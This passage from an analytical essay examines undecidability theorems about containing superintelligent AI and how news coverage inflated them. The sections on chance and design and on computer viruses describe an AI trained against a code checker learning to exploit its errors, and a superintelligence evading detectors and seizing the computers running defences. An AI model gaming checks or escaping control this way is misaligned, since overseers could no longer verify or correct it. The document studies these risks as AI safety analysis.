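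The proof is a reduction from the halting problem:

1. Take any Turing machine M with an input, and write a sentence that describes a finite table with a row for each moment and a column for each square of tape.
2. The sentence states that the first row contains the input, that each row follows from the one before by M's instructions, and that M halts in one of the rows.
3. If M halts, the record of its run is a finite structure in which the sentence is true. If M runs forever, there is no such structure.
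4. The opposite of the sentence is therefore true in all finite structures exactly when M never halts. An algorithm that could confirm every such truth could confirm every case of non-halting, which is impossible.

Gumbau Mezquita uses this theorem against Melo and colleagues' proposal to build AI from finite machines that always stop. He accepts that a checker can decide whether one particular finite structure is safe by searching through it. But he argues that a self-modifying AI needs a guarantee for whatever finite configuration it turns itself into next, and therefore for all finite configurations.

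This reply is unconvincing for an AI that stays on a fixed set of computers. Any new program it writes has to fit in their memory, so the program is included in the possible states of that finite system. If the AI might acquire more computers, its developers could ask for a guarantee that covers every configuration up to some enormous size. There are only finitely many of these, if we ignore differences in labelling. Trakhtenbrot's theorem becomes relevant only if there is no maximum size.

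Even then, it rules out only a method that works for all sentences. People often prove that a particular program works for inputs of any size, for example that a sorting program puts lists of any length in order.

Gumbau Mezquita's practical point is stronger. He compares finite verification to chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions. Each has a best move, but nobody could search them all. He adds that checking one finite system can be PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. He describes this as an explosion in the memory required, but problems in PSPACE need only polynomial memory by definition. The time required is more likely to explode. PSPACE-hardness also concerns the worst case, and some questions about chess are easy. For example, bishops move only diagonally, so one that starts on a white square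 can never reach a black one, and proving this doesn't require searching through positions.

### How often random programs are hard to check

Theorems about the worst case don't show how often a simple test would fail. To investigate this, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple imaginary computer, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. A program counted as unsafe if it would ever perform a certain forbidden operation. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and approved it if it hadn't performed that operation by then.

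Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and most of those revealed it quickly. These are the results for the longest programs:

| Length of the test | Unsafe 24-instruction programs that it missed |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2% |
| 16 steps | 2.9% |
| 32 steps | 0.2% |

A 64-step test missed only two unsafe programs in the whole experiment, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. At every program length, at least half of the unsafe programs performed the forbidden operation within six steps.

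These figures call for caution for two reasons. Pérez-Acle left out programs whose long-run behaviour could not be established, and these may include some of the hardest cases. The programs were also random lists of instructions, which tend to stop or fall into a short loop almost at once. Useful software, by contrast, often runs for billions of steps before it does anything new.

Longer tests didn't help with every rule. Pérez-Acle also tested whether programs revealed a secret, by running each one with two different secrets and comparing what it published. Some programs published the same endless sequence both times, but at different speeds. Pérez-Acle's definition ignores timing, so these programs revealed nothing under it, but one output was longer than the other whenever the test stopped. A test of 1,024 steps rejected 5,433 harmless programs, and one of 4,096 steps rejected 5,434.

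A short, readable program can also defeat any test of this kind. The program that acts only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture passed tests of up to a million steps, during which it examined every even number up to 2,000,004. Passing is weak evidence that the program will never act, since mathematicians had already checked the conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Pérez-Acle wrote a similar program that looks for a square of at least one million, and the test caught it at step 1,001.

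A mathematical discovery can turn a hard case like this into an easy one. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version of Goldbach's conjecture, according to the Chinese news report *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (凤凰网, 2026). In this version, each of the two numbers that add up to the even number needs only an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats, so 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 qualifies even though it isn't prime. The proof has passed a check in Lean. A program that acts only if it finds a counterexample to the weaker statement is therefore provably safe, while the original program's safety is still an open problem.

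### Why the answer depends on the machine

Mathematicians have also tried to calculate what share of programs is hard to judge. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013; result first published in 2006) gives a quick method that solves the halting problem for almost all Turing machines of one common type. The share of machines it can judge approaches 100% as the number of internal states grows.

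These machines start at the left end of a tape that continues forever to the right. A randomly chosen machine with a huge number of states will almost always spend its early steps entering states it hasn't used before. Each new state is equally likely to send it left or right, so it wanders at random. George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a walk eventually returns to its starting point with probability 1, and the same reasoning shows that the machine will almost certainly step off the left end of the tape, which ends the computation. The method runs a machine until it halts, falls off the tape or repeats a state, which takes at most as many steps as the machine has states.

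The halting problem is easy for almost all of these machines because they fall off the end of the tape before doing anything interesting. If the tape is endless in both directions, a machine can't fall off and the proof fails. For those machines, Hamkins and Miasnikov show only that the problem is easy for about 13.5%, which have no instruction to halt. A machine with n states has 2n instructions, and each has a 1/(n + 1) chance of leading to a halt. The probability that none does is (n/(n + 1))²ⁿ, which approaches 1/e², or about 13.5%, as n grows.

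Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, calls the falling machines an example of "an anomaly stealing the result", because the theorem holds for a reason that has little to do with what makes halting difficult. Valmari illustrates the problem with an invented programming language that is the same as C++, except that a program stops immediately unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. People could still write any program in this language, but almost every random program would be trivial to judge.

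The opposite is true of some other programming languages. In 2005 Köhler and colleagues studied languages in which each program's equivalents, the programs that do the same thing, make up a fixed share of all sufficiently long programs. Valmari reports that for such a language there is an error rate above zero that every method that always answers yes or no must reach at some program length. This is because a method that fails on one program may also fail on its equivalents, and so on a fixed share of all longer programs.

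But that share can be tiny. Suppose a language ignores any text after the end of a program. Versions of a 1,000-bit program with different text after it may then make up as little as one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of all longer programs. An error rate this small never falls to zero, but it is too small for anyone to notice.

The answer can also depend on what input the programs receive. For the language that ignores extra text, Valmari shows that a method can achieve any failure rate above zero if the programs have no input. Most long programs are short programs followed by ignored text, so a table of answers for the short ones is enough. If each program receives its own full text as input, the ignored part can affect what it does, and there is a failure rate that no method can stay below at every length. Valmari could not establish whether C++ has enough equivalent programs for this kind of theorem to apply.

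These calculations therefore don't show how common hard cases are in general. They also treat all programs of the same size as equally likely, whereas people and AI systems write programs for a purpose. How often a checker fails on that kind of code has to be measured.

### Chance and design

A low failure rate is reassuring only if nobody is looking for the failures. Suppose a checker wrongly approves one dangerous program in a million. If dangerous programs arise by accident, the checker will stop nearly all of them. But an attacker who can test programs against a copy of the checker may need only about a million attempts to find one that gets through, and could then reuse it.

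Pérez-Acle found that a 128-step test caught every unsafe program among those whose behaviour could be established, but also that any fixed checker that always answers, and is faster than running the program, is wrong about some program built to make it fail. A better checker would still have weak points of its own. An operator can avoid wrong approvals by using a checker that rejects whatever it can't prove safe, but it will also reject some harmless programs.

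Training can produce the attack without anyone intending it. If developers repeatedly train an AI to write code that a particular checker approves, the training rewards safe code and wrongly approved code equally. Over many rounds, the AI may learn to write code that exploits the checker's mistakes. The checker could then fail far more often than it did when the developers measured its failure rate before training.

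### The precedent of computer viruses

A similar theorem applies to computer viruses. Fred Cohen, one of the first researchers to study them, defined a virus as a program that changes other programs so that they contain a copy of it, possibly an altered one. In 1984 he argued that no detector can correctly decide for every program whether it is a virus. His proof also uses a program that runs the detector on its own code and does the opposite of what the detector predicts.

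Companies developed antivirus software anyway, and it became standard on personal computers. Early products mainly looked for pieces of code from known viruses, and later ones also watched for suspicious behaviour. They missed some viruses and flagged some harmless files, but they stopped a great many infections. Cohen was right that perfect detection is impossible, but his proof didn't show how useful an imperfect detector would be.

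Antivirus software works partly because attackers reuse their viruses. Once somebody has found a new virus, antivirus companies can add it to their lists and protect everyone else. The first victims lose something, but they can usually recover, for example by restoring their files from a backup.

A superintelligence might remove both advantages. It could write a new program for every attack, so a list of known programs would be little help. It might also be much better than human attackers at predicting what a detector will miss. And if its first successful attack gave it control of the computers that run the defences, people might have no chance to learn from their mistake.

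The people running a superintelligence could also be in a stronger position than the makers of antivirus software, who have to let customers install almost any program. A superintelligence's operators could run only code that comes with a proof, limit how long it runs and keep it off the internet. These restrictions would make the system less useful, and competing operators might be tempted to drop them.

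## How the press and policymakers received the proofs

In January 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues published their proof that no single algorithm can judge correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will harm people. By mid-month, news sites were reporting that nobody would be able to control a superintelligent AI. Much of the shift from the first claim to the second was already in the press release.

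### The paper and its press releases

The published paper was in most ways more cautious than the 2016 preprint. Alfonseca and colleagues limited their claim to "total containment", conceded that a checker's error rate could be tiny, and added a glossary entry on the halting problem, which explains that people can predict whether some programs will halt, but not every program. The entry wrongly defines the halting problem as an algorithm that always makes this prediction, although no such algorithm exists. They also made the paper sound stronger in one way, by changing their description of the simulations that strict containment requires from "infeasible" in the preprint to "impossible" in the published abstract.

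Two of the researchers worked at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. According to the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, the researchers had shown that it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI". The release leaves out the error rate and the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, which the argument needs in order to apply a result about all programs to superintelligence. "Control" is also broader than what the theorem covers, since people also control an AI through the way they design and train it.

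Near the end, the release says that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would harm the world, but the paper's claim is that no single algorithm can solve "an arbitrary instance" of the problem. Without the phrase "an arbitrary instance", readers can't tell whether the release means that every algorithm gets some AI wrong, which follows from the theorem, or that one AI defeats every algorithm, which doesn't.

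The release adds that nobody can build such an algorithm "in our current paradigm of computing". Quantum computers can't solve the halting problem either, because an ordinary computer can simulate them, though extremely slowly. The release's wording might lead readers to think that quantum computers could help.

Several outlets repeated an explanation by Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers. He said that an algorithm for stopping an AI from destroying the world might halt its own operations. People would then not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI, which would make the algorithm "unusable". This explanation is confusing because people can easily see whether a program has stopped. The difficulty is that they may not know whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Even then, they could use the algorithm safely by keeping the AI switched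 off until the analysis finished, though they might wait forever.

IMDEA Networks, another institute involved in the research, published a release with much of the same text, *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Its title describes control as a challenge rather than as impossible.

### The headlines of January 2021

Trade publications reprinted parts of the Max Planck text under new headlines. Technology Decisions' *Can we control super-intelligent AI?* (2021) answers its title with "Scientists think not", while ProcessOnline's *Super-intelligent AI would be uncontrollable* (2021) states the claim as fact in its title. Fanatical Futurist (2021) wrongly told readers that scientists had run an experiment to prove this, when they had only written a proof a few lines long.

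TNW's *Containment algorithms won't stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021) stayed closer to the paper. Its headline refers to algorithms rather than every form of control, and the article quotes the assumption about universal machines. The headline is still too strong, since a containment algorithm could stop many dangerous programs without being right about all of them.

Manuel Alfonseca, the paper's first author, summarised the result much better than most of the headlines did. Synced's 2021 article was headlined "Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI? New Study Says 'No'", but Alfonseca told the site that a superintelligence "can be controlled in some cases, but not all". He thought the same would be true of AI as intelligent as people, and asked whether it is possible to control a human being in all circumstances. He added that AI might never reach the human level,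 in which case the theorem would be "just a theoretical exercise".

| Source | What is supposed to be impossible |
|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues, main text | One algorithm that solves every case of the containment problem |
| Alfonseca and colleagues, abstract | "Total containment", in principle |
| Max Planck Society, title | Controlling superintelligent machines |
| TNW, headline | Stopping superintelligent AI with containment algorithms |
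| ProcessOnline, headline | Controlling superintelligent AI |
| Alfonseca, in Synced | Controlling a superintelligence in all circumstances |

Charles Q. Choi covered the paper for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Lifeboat Foundation's *Superintelligent AI May Be Impossible to Control; That’s the Good News* (2021) and Electronic Specifier's *Good news about superintelligent AI* republished parts of the article. Choi kept two qualifiers, writing that control "may be theoretically impossible", but also wrote that the research "quashes any hope" of detecting a superintelligent AI when it is about to appear. The researchers had said only that we "may not even know" when superintelligent machines have arrived, and even that claim relied on a doubtful use of Rice's theorem.

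### A different argument under the same headline

Some coverage replaced the proof with another argument. ScienceAlert published a story by David Nield in January 2021 and updated it two years later. Nield (2023), in the updated version, *Calculations Suggest It'll Be Impossible to Control a Super-Intelligent AI*, wrote that scientists had "crunched the numbers" on whether we could control a superintelligent AI and that the answer was "Almost definitely not". The proof involves no numerical calculation, and "almost" suggests a probability, which the theorem doesn't provide.

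Nield's main explanation is that controlling a superintelligence would require simulating it, and that we can't simulate what we don't understand. But people can run a copy of a program without understanding it, as they do with language models every day. The theorem doesn't depend on programs being incomprehensible either, since HaltHarm, the program in the proof, has only two instructions, both easy to understand.

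Later in the article, Nield fairly explains that we can settle the halting problem for some programs but not for all of them. He then makes another mistake, writing that a superintelligence could hold every possible program in its memory at once. No finite memory could do this, because there are infinitely many programs. The mistake probably comes from the paper's abstract, which assumes that a superintelligence will contain a program that "includes all the programs" a universal machine can execute. But a universal machine only has to run whichever program somebody gives it.

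Mind Matters' *Researchers* (2021) quotes the original version of Nield's opening and wrongly attributes it to the paper's media release. Readers who took the quotation for the researchers' own account were therefore reading a journalist's instead.

CSER responded a month after this coverage, partly to the popular summaries. It also put some of the blame on the researchers, writing that their conclusions were "not clearly explained". This seems fair to me, given the paper's title.

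### "Perfect" and "guaranteed" in 2026

King's College London's press release on the 2026 AI alignment paper *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* was more cautious than the paper itself. In the abstract, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues claim to prove "the inevitability of misalignment" and the impossibility of "full orchestrated controllability". King's announced instead that "perfect guaranteed alignment" was impossible, and gave the release a title about diversity.

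An AI that makes one harmless mistake a year isn't perfectly aligned, but few people would mind. Of the two qualifiers, "guaranteed" matters more, because undecidability limits only what a general method can establish about AI systems.

Choi also reported on this paper for *IEEE Spectrum*, under the headline "Perfectly Aligning AI's Values With Humanity's Is Impossible", which keeps "perfect" but omits "guaranteed". The news aggregator PulseAugur omitted both words in its headline, "AI alignment is mathematically impossible, scientists find". Its page contains a summary written by Google's Gemini and lists Choi's more careful headline directly underneath.

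ScienceBlog's *Why Perfect AI Alignment Is Mathematically Impossible* includes the word "perfect" in its title but not in its conclusion. It concludes that, if the researchers are right, everyone in AI safety who assumes that alignment is achievable in principle is working towards "a target that doesn't exist". The omission matters because most of these people could do without perfect alignment.

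The same article wrongly describes the proof as reducing the prediction of an agent's behaviour to the halting problem. The proof reduces the halting problem to a question about agents, and a reduction in the other direction wouldn't show that predicting agents is hard.

Dolan (2026) covered the paper for the psychology news site PsyPost and named the proposed remedy in the headline, *Fascinating new research suggests artificial neurodivergence could help solve the AI alignment problem*. Hector Zenil, the paper's senior author, told Dolan that the result "does not mean AI safety is hopeless" and called perfect, permanent alignment too strong an ideal. He still said that some misalignment is unavoidable in sufficiently general systems, but the halting problem doesn't show this.

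### Turing against the singularity

In September 2026 another story drew the opposite conclusion from the same mathematics. InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence") (2026) claims that a truly all-powerful digital mind is impossible. The story came from the French science site Futura via the news agency RBC-Ukraine. The web address of Futura's article contains a stronger claim, "why AI will never surpass us".

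According to InternetUA, Turing's proof refutes the idea of a technological singularity that futurists such as Ray Kurzweil have promoted. The article reaches this conclusion by describing the singularity as a time when machines that teach themselves will solve every problem, and the theorem does rule that out. But Chalmers's version requires only a series of machines that are each better than the last, and none of them has to solve the halting problem.

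The article then turns to Rice's theorem and concludes that no AI could fully check another AI and guarantee its safety under all conditions. This is consistent with its earlier conclusion that mathematics rules out an all-knowing AI. But that earlier conclusion is reassuring only to people who thought an AI had to be all-knowing to be dangerous.

### The study in the *Transactions*

In October 2026 a Ukrainian news site reported in Russian that a study in the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* had shown that completely safe AI is impossible. The story's two headlines are *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI has been proved mathematically") and one that omits "absolutely" and says scientists consider "safe AI" impossible.

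The site gives no author, title or date for the study. One of the article's two main barriers to safe AI is Rice's theorem, which Rice published in that journal in 1953. The supposed new study may well be Rice's paper, which was then 73 years old. I can't be sure, and his paper can't be the article's only source, because the article also covers a quantum algorithm from 1996.

The other barrier is time. The article's example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. At a billion routes a second, trying every order would take 77 years for 20 cities and 8.4 quadrillion years for 30, according to the article. A quantum computer could cut the 30-city search to six months, but a few more cities would make the search impractically long again.

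These calculations are about right for trying every route, but nobody has to do that. In 2006 mathematicians used methods that rule out enormous numbers of routes at once to prove that they had found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. Tools for verifying neural networks also rely on ruling out many cases at once.

The article's AI example is even less worrying. Checking six safety parameters with ten settings each means examining a million combinations, which the article presents as a sign of the colossal computing power required. A computer that checks a billion combinations a second would finish in a thousandth of a second. Real AI systems have far more settings, but the hard part is usually deciding what to check for.

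The word "impossible" in a headline doesn't always refer to undecidability. A contributor to Scientific American called AI alignment "a fool's errand" because AI systems are too large and complex to test adequately. Pointing out the limits of Rice's theorem doesn't answer this argument, which has to be addressed separately.

### What people have asked for

Popular accounts exaggerated the containment proof into a claim that safe AI is mathematically impossible. CSER noted that if this were true, people would have to move resources away from AI safety and even from formal verification, which already helps engineers write reliable software. The exaggeration could therefore have harmed the work most likely to reduce the danger from AI.

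In the 2023 update, Nield followed the account of the theorem with a mention of an open letter whose signatories, including Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, asked for a pause of at least six months in AI development. They wanted developers to build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". The theorem does not rule out such confidence, because people can be confident about one system without a method that works for every program. If control really were impossible, six months of safety work would achieve nothing, and the signatories should have asked for a permanent ban.

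Yampolskiy, who has published several of the impossibility arguments, has also taken his concerns to a general audience. In February 2023, he and Otto Barten, who directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit in Amsterdam, warned readers of *TIME* about the speed of AI progress in *Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever* (Barten and Yampolskiy, 2023). They asked AI researchers and entrepreneurs at least to keep the public informed, because the behaviour of language models at the time suggested that a machine far more intelligent than people might be closer than expected. The theorems had not changed, so the new urgency must have come from what the models could do.

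Yampolskiy's stricter advice from 2012, which Alfonseca and colleagues quote, was never to let an AI out of its box. People who follow this advice avoid the problem in the containment proof, because they don't have to judge whether the AI is safe to release, but they also give up most of the AI's benefits.

A case for a ban therefore needs both the theorem and the premise that every imperfect way of checking and controlling a superintelligence would leave too much risk. Someone could reasonably believe that premise, but supporting it would require evidence about how AI systems behave and how well safety methods have worked, as well as a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

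Zenil and his colleagues want a variety of AI systems that keep one another in check. In the release from King's College London, Zenil said the work introduces "new guidelines for orchestrating future AI systems". The evidence comes from debates between language models on ten controversial topics, such as universal basic income and human genetic engineering, which produced 1,029 comments, according to Dolan. In each debate, a person or another model argued against the consensus. The open models changed their positions more often than the commercial ones, which rarely did.

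King's College London said the commercial models were hard to push into harmful positions, but their rigidity would also make them harder to correct. Other agents can more easily talk the open models out of a bad position, but can probably talk them into one more easily too. The debates measured what models said, not whether one AI could stop another from doing damage. ScienceBlog pointed out that nobody had tested the idea on AI that runs infrastructure or makes medical decisions, and Zenil told Dolan that the results were not "a finished governance blueprint".

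In an essay for Springer Nature Communities, researchers call AI's divergence from human norms "a logical consequence" of open-ended intelligence, but their recommendations are more modest. They want people to monitor AI for early signs of misalignment and adopt rules that can change with it. This advice is sensible even for someone who rejects their argument, because misalignment is worth looking for even if it is only possible.

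Some coverage of the proofs has also given reasons not to worry. Mind Matters, which belongs to a centre that promotes "human exceptionalism", reported the containment result, then suggested that readers might be looking at "a Robogeddon that can't happen". Its reasons were that machines may be unable to design smarter machines, and that recent progress came mostly from more computing power and data rather than new techniques. Neither reason depends on the halting problem, and the second isn't much comfort, since a system built with old techniques can still be dangerous.

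According to ScienceBlog, the 2026 alignment paper also argues against fears of AI doom. Its reasoning is that AI systems have no evolved desires to help or harm people, so the main danger is people who misuse them. But if nobody can fully predict advanced AI, as the proof is meant to show, the researchers can't also be confident that it won't become dangerous without a malicious user.

How lawmakers word a requirement can determine whether companies can meet it. No company could obey a law that required a tool able to classify every possible program correctly as safe or harmful. A law could instead require a company to prove a specific property of a specific system before releasing it. That might be very expensive, and for some properties nobody would know how to write the proof, but the company could always comply by not releasing the system.
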